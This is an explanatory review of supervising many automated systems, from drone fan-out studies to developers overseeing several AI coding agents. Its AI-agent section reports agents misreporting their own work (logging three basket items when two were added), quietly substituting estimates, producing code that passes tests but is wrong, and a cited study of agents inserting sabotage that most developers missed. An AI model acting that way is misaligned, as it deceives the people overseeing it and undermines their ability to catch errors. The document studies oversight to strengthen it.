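Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built the calculation on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a system works acceptably while the operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long it then needs the operator. They described a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is long on open ground and short among trees. The formula is

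fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where the 1 stands for the system that the operator is dealing with while the others run.

Suppose a system runs unattended for 12 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's time. It occupies the operator for 3 of every 15 minutes, so five such systems take up all of the operator's time. The formula gives the same fan-out, 12/3 + 1 = 5. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about 1.

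Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a version that counts only the systems doing useful work at a given moment. If each system in the example stops while the operator attends to it, an average of four out of five are working, so their version gives 4. If the systems keep working during the interaction, both versions give 5.

A system can have a long neglect time because it is slow rather than capable. A robot that moves at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done.

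Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. The operator has to choose which system to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do next and give the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more systems, and the operator may have forgotten more about each one since last dealing with it. Adding systems can therefore lengthen the interaction time, which the formula treats as fixed.

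### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten hidden targets. Each participant had 18 robots, far more than one person was likely to use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number in motion. Some of the first participants collected their payment without trying hard, so the researchers instead had eight people at a time race for cash prizes. The table shows the average fan-out for three kinds of robot.

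| Robot's response to an obstacle | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% of the maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer to its goal | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around obstacles it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People gave commands to all three kinds of robot in the same way, so the formula predicts about the same effort per interaction for each kind. In both sets of races, the estimated effort did not differ significantly between the robots. This supports the formula only moderately, because the researchers did not measure effort directly. They calculated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the fan-out.

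Later races showed where the formula is too simple. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, as expected, but the effort per interaction also fell, by more than a quarter. People running fewer robots apparently spent less time monitoring and switching between them. Fan-out for the planning robots also dropped, from 5.1 to 4.0, when people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

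The simulated robots never crashed, so neglecting one could waste time but not cause damage. A delay in attending to an aircraft may be much more serious.

### Time spent waiting

The basic formula assumes that a system gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identified three reasons why an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) may have to wait:

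- the operator is busy with another aircraft, so a queue forms;
- the operator has started on the problem but needs time to get reoriented, decide what to do and give the command;
- the operator has not noticed that the aircraft needs help.

The second kind of delay, which includes the cost of switching between aircraft, is already part of interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell added the other two to the formula as waiting time:

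fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each 3-minute interaction in the example comes after a 1-minute wait, the fan-out falls from 5 to 12/4 + 1 = 4.

The formula counts each minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's time. This is reasonable when an operator sits idle without noticing a problem. But when an aircraft waits in a queue, the operator is already working on another one, so the formula counts the same minute twice. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as a cautious upper limit on how many vehicles one person could control, not an exact prediction.

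Waiting time also depends on the number of systems, which the formula is meant to calculate. The table illustrates this with a standard queueing calculation that is not from the study. The calculation assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 12 and 3 minutes, and that the operator notices every request immediately.

| Systems | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
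|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 0.6 minutes |
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes |

With three systems, putting the 1.4-minute wait into the formula gives a fan-out of 3.7, so three are within the limit. With four systems, the longer wait gives 3.2, so four are too many. Random timing alone reduces the number of systems one person can supervise from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and an operator with four of these systems is busy for almost that much of the time.

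### Four aircraft and an unnoticed problem

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated UAVs on a mission against enemy air defences. Most had some piloting experience, but none had operated UAVs professionally. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operators changed plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

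The average recorded times were 82 seconds for interaction, 35 seconds for queueing and 264 seconds for problems the operator had not noticed. For example, some operators forgot to fire at a target and left an aircraft circling, and some let one fly into a dangerous area. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the researchers included the waits in the formula, the predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the computer helped the operator.

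The drop was smallest for operators whose aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. It was largest for operators whose computer highlighted busy periods in the schedule and suggested changes. This advice was meant to reduce their workload but became another concurrent task. The operators fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

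Only three people used each kind of computer support, so the differences between the kinds of support are uncertain. Participants supervising four aircraft lost a great deal of time to unnoticed problems. The experiment did not test any other number of aircraft, so the capacities had to be calculated.

### How many vehicles people have handled

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compiled the highest numbers of vehicles that operators had handled effectively in earlier simulations.

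| Vehicles and task | Most handled by one person |
|---|---|
| UAVs that the operator navigates while also running the camera | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| UAVs that propose actions for the operator to approve (two sets of experiments) | 4 |
| Armed UAVs attacking air defences | 5 |
| Search munitions that coordinate among themselves | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | 11 |
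| Cruise missiles that the operator can redirect in flight | 12 |

The number of systems one person can handle rises as the automation does more, which fits the idea that longer neglect times increase fan-out. But the tasks differ as much as the automation does. A cruise missile flies one way and leaves little time to intervene, so handling 12 of them isn't comparable to handling 12 reconnaissance aircraft. The researchers also judged each study's level of automation afterwards, and most of the original studies relied on expert observers to decide whether performance was acceptable.

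There is less evidence about what happens beyond these limits. Olsen and Goodrich expected performance to rise as an operator gets more robots, then level off when the operator has no attention left. But for the armed UAVs, a model that Cummings and colleagues describe predicts that performance is best with two to four aircraft and significantly worse beyond about five. The model accounts for fuel, missed targets and delays.

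The work each vehicle requires of the operator may matter more than the number of vehicles. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied highly experienced UAV operators in a simulated control room. They concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 aircraft by checking that they were working properly, but could control only up to three when also managing their missions and cameras. Once a single operator had reached the limit, a team controlling the same number of aircraft generally did better.

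An operator can also handle the expected number of vehicles and still make serious errors. Cummings and colleagues review a 2006 study in which operators supervised up to eight armed aircraft. The operators got used to automatically accepting the aircraft's proposals, which were usually correct. With more automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. Careless approvals take little interaction time, so they make the fan-out look higher.

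Approval by default takes even less time, because a system that acts unless someone objects needs no operator time when a wrong decision goes unchallenged. In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave its operators about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had too little training, and their displays were confusing and often wrong, so complacency is only one possible explanation.

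### Failures that send no request

By definition, neglect time ends when a system's performance falls below an acceptable level, whether or not the system reports it. Researchers can much more easily record when a system stops or asks for help, but if they use requests to mark the end of neglect time, silent failures make a system look easier to supervise. Suppose the system in the example has a problem every 12 minutes and reports each one. If a software change leaves half of these problems unreported, requests come every 24 minutes on average, and the calculated fan-out rises from 5 to 24/3 + 1 = 9, although the system has become harder to supervise.

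A careless operator can also raise the figure. Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it detected any problem. Each such intervention cuts short the robot's period of independent activity. If the operator does not notice the dead end, the robot keeps moving until it gets stuck, and Olsen and Wood's measure counts that extra movement as useful activity. Their measure works for comparing control systems whose users pay equal attention, but a high figure can reflect either a reliable robot or an operator who trusts it too much.

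Cummings and Mitchell's waiting time covers part of the gap because it includes problems that operators failed to notice. However, they recorded these waits only while the operator was doing nothing else. If an operator overlooked one aircraft's problem because another aircraft needed attention, those minutes did not count as a failure to notice. Operators in the multi-task complacency experiments are in the same situation. Measuring the wait also requires knowing when each problem began. A simulator records this, but outside the laboratory a problem that nobody notices may leave no record.

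One remedy is for the supervisor to check each system's work whenever it signals for help. If a proper check lengthens the interaction in the example from 3 minutes to 6, the fan-out falls to 12/6 + 1 = 3, even if no system has to wait. But a failure that begins just after one check can still go unnoticed for the next 12 minutes.

To catch failures sooner, the operator has to inspect systems that have not asked for help. This is the sampling problem again, with whole systems in place of gauges. If an inspection takes *c* minutes, the operator inspects each system every *T* minutes, and the system keeps working meanwhile, then the number of systems that fill the operator's time is

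1 / [interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time) + *c*/*T*].

The table illustrates this with the original example, using 3-minute interactions and separate 1-minute inspections. It assumes that requests never wait, that only an inspection reveals a silent failure, and that every inspection reveals any failure present.

| Inspection of each system | Systems that fill the operator's time | Silent failures found within 5 minutes |
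|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | None |
| Every 15 minutes | 3.75 | 33% |
| Every 7.5 minutes | 3 | 67% |
| Every 5 minutes | 2.5 | 100% |

The operator in the first row answers every request promptly and has no backlog, but finds none of the silent failures. A manager who looked only at response times would miss this and conclude that the operator could supervise five systems. An operator who has to find every silent failure within 5 minutes can supervise only two. As with the gauges, this much inspection is worthwhile only if missed failures are frequent or harmful enough.

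Real inspections can take much longer than a minute. In the first study by Porat and colleagues, five operators each monitored the health of five UAVs by comparing 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. They could see only one aircraft's readings at a time, and checking each aircraft took 5 minutes. A full round took 25 minutes, so the operators found most faults late. They said they could not imagine taking on a sixth aircraft, even though monitoring was their only task.

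The researchers then put all the readings on one screen and marked each as normal, close to a limit or faulty, so many of the faults were no longer silent. A full check of one aircraft now took 2 minutes, and the operators detected most faults early, after an average of 5 seconds. They did equally well with ten aircraft. The same people had used the older display at least a month before, so practice may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain such a large change.

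This solution works only for failures that a computer can detect, such as an engine reading outside its normal range. Operators were no faster at noticing that an aircraft had strayed from its route or at finding the source of a fault. A robot heading into a dead end may also have normal readings, so the operator still has to check where it is going.

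## Supervising several AI agents at once

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Software developers who run several at once work much like an operator with several drones. They give each agent a task, do something else while it runs, and return to answer questions or review the output. An agent's work can also fail silently, for example when a program passes every automatic test but does the wrong thing. Research on this kind of supervision is recent, and most studies are small and took place inside large technology companies.

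### Starting, leaving and returning

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation within Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. On average, these developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several agent sessions at once, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions. Each person's maximum was usually between three and eight, though one person sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

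The developers had started running several agents at once to fill the time they spent waiting for a single one, but they then spent that time supervising the agents. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Ten of the 14 arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, while the others gave each session a full screen and switched between them. With either arrangement, they often missed an update when they turned away briefly. They were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, which needed a prompt response.

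An agent that stops to ask a question wastes time until someone answers, as the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment did when their operators had not noticed a problem. The developer eventually finds the agent waiting, but if it guesses the answer and carries on, nothing alerts the developer that it had a question.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who used agents daily about what they did while an agent worked. Ten said they often watched it to catch mistakes. Most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven also said they switched to other work.

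The researchers then gave 16 people a web application to build or short videos to make, with one agent at a time. When participants had only the agent's normal screen, the median wait was 76 seconds. They left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time on other tabs. They were probably away for longer than that, because this figure leaves out phones and other programs.

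Pu and colleagues argued that people who leave an agent running while they do something else are dividing their monitoring between two tasks rather than switching cleanly from one to the other. The agent may finish, stall or need an answer at any moment, so they have to keep both tasks in mind. "You're constantly checking," one participant said. If Pu and colleagues are right, people do worse at the other task the whole time they are away from the agent, and also need a moment to reorient when they return. The evidence comes mainly from what participants said, since a record of open tabs cannot show what they were thinking about.

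Developers in an earlier set of interviews rarely watched their agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, and they had much more to say about reviewing the results afterwards. The researchers suspected this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Watching also did little good, because developers who spotted an agent going wrong found it hard to steer it back. One described having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

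The developers reviewed results more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of serious software that other people relied on, while another was content to let the agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Both choices may have been sensible, so leaving a result unread is not in itself evidence of complacency.

### A dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues built a tool to make parallel agents easier to supervise and tested it with 16 developers, nearly all of whom were fairly new to working this way. The tool suggested which tasks could run side by side and which would clash because they changed the same file. It also kept summaries of each agent's work and had a dashboard showing which agents were running, finished or waiting for an answer.

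Each developer worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, and had up to 20 minutes for each project. Each project had six tickets (written requests for particular changes). The table shows the average results. The last three rows are the developers' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
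| Most agents used at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed input | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster with the tool, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The developers felt much better informed about their agents but not much better able to correct them.

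It is unclear how much of the gain in speed came from the dashboard, because the tool also planned the work and the developers watched a short video about supervising agents before using it. In an exploratory analysis, improvements in planning and coordination correlated with higher measured productivity, while improvements in monitoring correlated with developers feeling more efficient. This suggests that avoiding clashes between agents may have mattered more than noticing sooner when one had stopped.

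The trial also did not test whether developers caught their agents' mistakes, because it did not require them to review the code. The researchers confirmed that each ticket reported as complete corresponded to a real change in the program, but those changes could still contain errors. One of the two developers who did not prefer the tool said they ended up "not thinking as hard" when using it.

### Checking the work of one agent

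*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would find errors planted in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with one agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. A passing check was therefore a little like the green "OK" light beside a faulty gauge in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery.

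Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Their confidence in a solution did little to indicate whether a defect remained. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where one did, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
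|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages.

One task was to write a program that added up a customer's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the defect. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

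Participants made extra checks in 92% of the tasks, but only about half of those checks exposed the defect. Participants usually recognised the defect when a check exposed it. They most often missed defects because they tested the wrong thing, so urging them to check more often would probably have helped little.

Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8). This does not show that more time would have helped on the other tasks, because fixing a defect itself takes time. Python skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, just as longer practice with automated gauges had not made people better at monitoring them.

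Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were well aimed. Everyone received this feedback, so ordinary practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the two. The second figure is based on only six people. Participants did equally well with silent defects before and after their first visible failure, so the evidence for a lasting effect is poor.

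The 39% should not be taken as a general detection rate. Detection ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which probably kept people more suspicious than a mostly reliable agent would. On the other hand, participants had no real stake in the result, and one said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort.

An external warning may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitoring program warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Participants in the Python study may have responded so much better to visible failures because they could not finish a task until the automatic checks passed, and a warning is easier to dismiss than a block on progress.

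If developers work faster but detect the same share of defects, they will miss more of them. Suppose a tool increases output by 63%, as in the dashboard trial, and developers catch 39% of silent defects with or without it. They would then miss 63% more defects in the same time. To keep the number of missed defects from rising, they would have to catch 63% of all silent defects, up from 39%. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different people doing different work.

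### Three tasks at once

For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, on three tasks at once. The tasks were to put a particular pizza in a shopping basket, list a website's appetizers that contained tuna, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of 12 at the third.

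Many of the errors were small and easy to overlook. In one attempt, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for young people and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

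The last case resembles a well-timed glance at a gauge. But every participant had three tasks, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught more with only one. A later study in the same series used recordings made with GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, so the agent in at least part of this research was unreliable by today's standards. Newer agents may make fewer errors of this kind, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot.

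In that later study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge finished results. They rejected 39% of the wrong results when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written answer linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

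The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used similar shortcuts. Many treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These shortcuts save a great deal of reading, but a developer who sees a good plan can miss mistakes the agent made in carrying it out.

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with an easier way to look up details. The twelve participants found errors faster with this combination, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), though a study this small could have missed a useful improvement. When they overlooked an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations, so making an agent's work easier to check can also make people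 surer of a wrong conclusion.

None of these studies varied the number of agents while planting errors in their work, so none is equivalent to the single-task and multi-task gauge experiments. A suitable experiment would have people check the same results, with the same errors, while one, three or five agents were running. One version would give everyone equal time for each result, and another would give them less time as agents were added. If adding agents made people miss more errors only in the second version, lack of time would be the likely cause, and divided attention would matter less.

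### How the task differs from watching gauges

An error in a program, unlike a gauge fault in the battery, stays there until someone changes it, so a developer who was busy when the agent made the error can still find it an hour later. Looking at the right moment therefore matters much less, provided that nobody has used the result yet. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent may delete files or make payments while it works, so a review at the end can come too late.

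Developers supervising several agents also have far more to look at. Long and colleagues cite a measurement in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. An adult reads about five. If one agent wrote 40 tokens a second without pausing, its user could keep up with 13% of the text. With three agents, that falls to about 4%. Agents pause, and much of what they write does not need reading, but nobody can supervise several of them by reading everything. Developers have to sample the output, and a faulty line of code, unlike a shifted pointer, may look exactly like a correct one.

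An agent's reliability is also largely unknown. The gauge automation handled a fixed share of nearly identical faults, but an agent may be excellent at one task and poor at the next. The rough threshold of 70% reliability for a useful aid is little help to a developer who does not know whether the agent meets it.

Experience can even mislead people, because they learn only about the errors they find. Suppose that 20% of an agent's results contain a silent error and the developer catches 39% of these. The developer will see an error in about 8% of the results, so the agent will seem 92% reliable when it is 80% reliable. In Foroughi's search experiment, people who missed the automation's rare errors likewise came to trust it more.

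Many agents ask permission before they act, which ought to prevent the worst surprises. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users who have to approve repeated requests often stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. This would fit a familiar pattern in which people check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong. To measure approval fatigue, researchers would need records from everyday use of how long each request stayed on screen, whether the user opened the details, and how often users turned on automatic approval.

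### Practical measures

Some remedies draw people's attention back to the agent while it is still working. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a chat that appeared next to the agent's window. People could use it to ask about the work in progress, and it listed decisions the agent had made without instructions. With Sidecar, participants left the agent's tab in seven of 63 waits and spent 13% of their waiting time on other tabs. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished.

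The side chat was also a concurrent task. The median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and many participants said they looked at Sidecar more than at the code the agent was writing. The trial measured attention and participants' impressions, but not whether the finished work had fewer errors.

Another approach is to have separate software monitor the agents and call the user when a decision needs human judgement. *JarvisBench* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this on 20 single-agent tasks and 10 projects that each had two or three lines of work. The agents' scores rose by 5 to 25 points out of 100 on the single tasks and by 13 to 28 points on the projects. On average, the software called the user at most once per task or project.

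In this test, another AI model played the user. It was always available and never had to break off from other work, whereas busy people may answer more slowly or carelessly. The agents in the comparison condition got no help after the first instruction, so some of the gain may come from having the user's preferences. The test does show that a few well-chosen questions can help a lot if the answers are good.

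The table lists these and other possible measures. "Tested" means that researchers tried the measure with people supervising AI agents.

| Measure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep agents' tasks separate and show the state of every agent on one screen | Tested for speed | More tickets completed, but no test of error detection |
| Show the requirements and the agent's assumptions beside the result | Tested for error finding | Errors found faster, with little change in accuracy |
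| Offer a side chat about the work during waits | Tested for attention | Less time on other tabs, but higher mental demand |
| Have software call the user for important decisions | Inferred | Better results with simulated users |
| Write a new test for each requirement that the supplied checks leave out | Inferred | Most people who fixed silent defects had made checks of this kind |
| Plant known errors during training and show people which ones they missed | Inferred | Better detection after feedback, and more checking by people who had seen an aid fail in training |
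| Limit the number of agents to what the developer can review | Inferred | Fan-out calculations |
| Slow down risky approvals and rotate reviewers | Inferred | Proposals by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Do some of the work by hand | Inferred | Experiments with periodic manual control of gauges |

The new tests are probably the best place to start, because they address the step where most people in the Python study went wrong. A developer could write them before seeing the agent's solution, so that a plausible solution doesn't influence what they think to test. Asking the same agent to write the tests is quicker, but if it has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake. The developer would at least have to check which requirements the tests cover.

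The number of agents one person supervises should depend on how long a proper review takes. Hurried reviews raise the fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, just as careless approvals do with drones. Reviewers are tempted to hurry when managers count completed tickets.

Developers could save time by reviewing throwaway prototypes lightly. Work that is hard to undo needs a check before the agent goes ahead, and a developer who is busy with another agent should be able to leave the first one paused until they have time to look.
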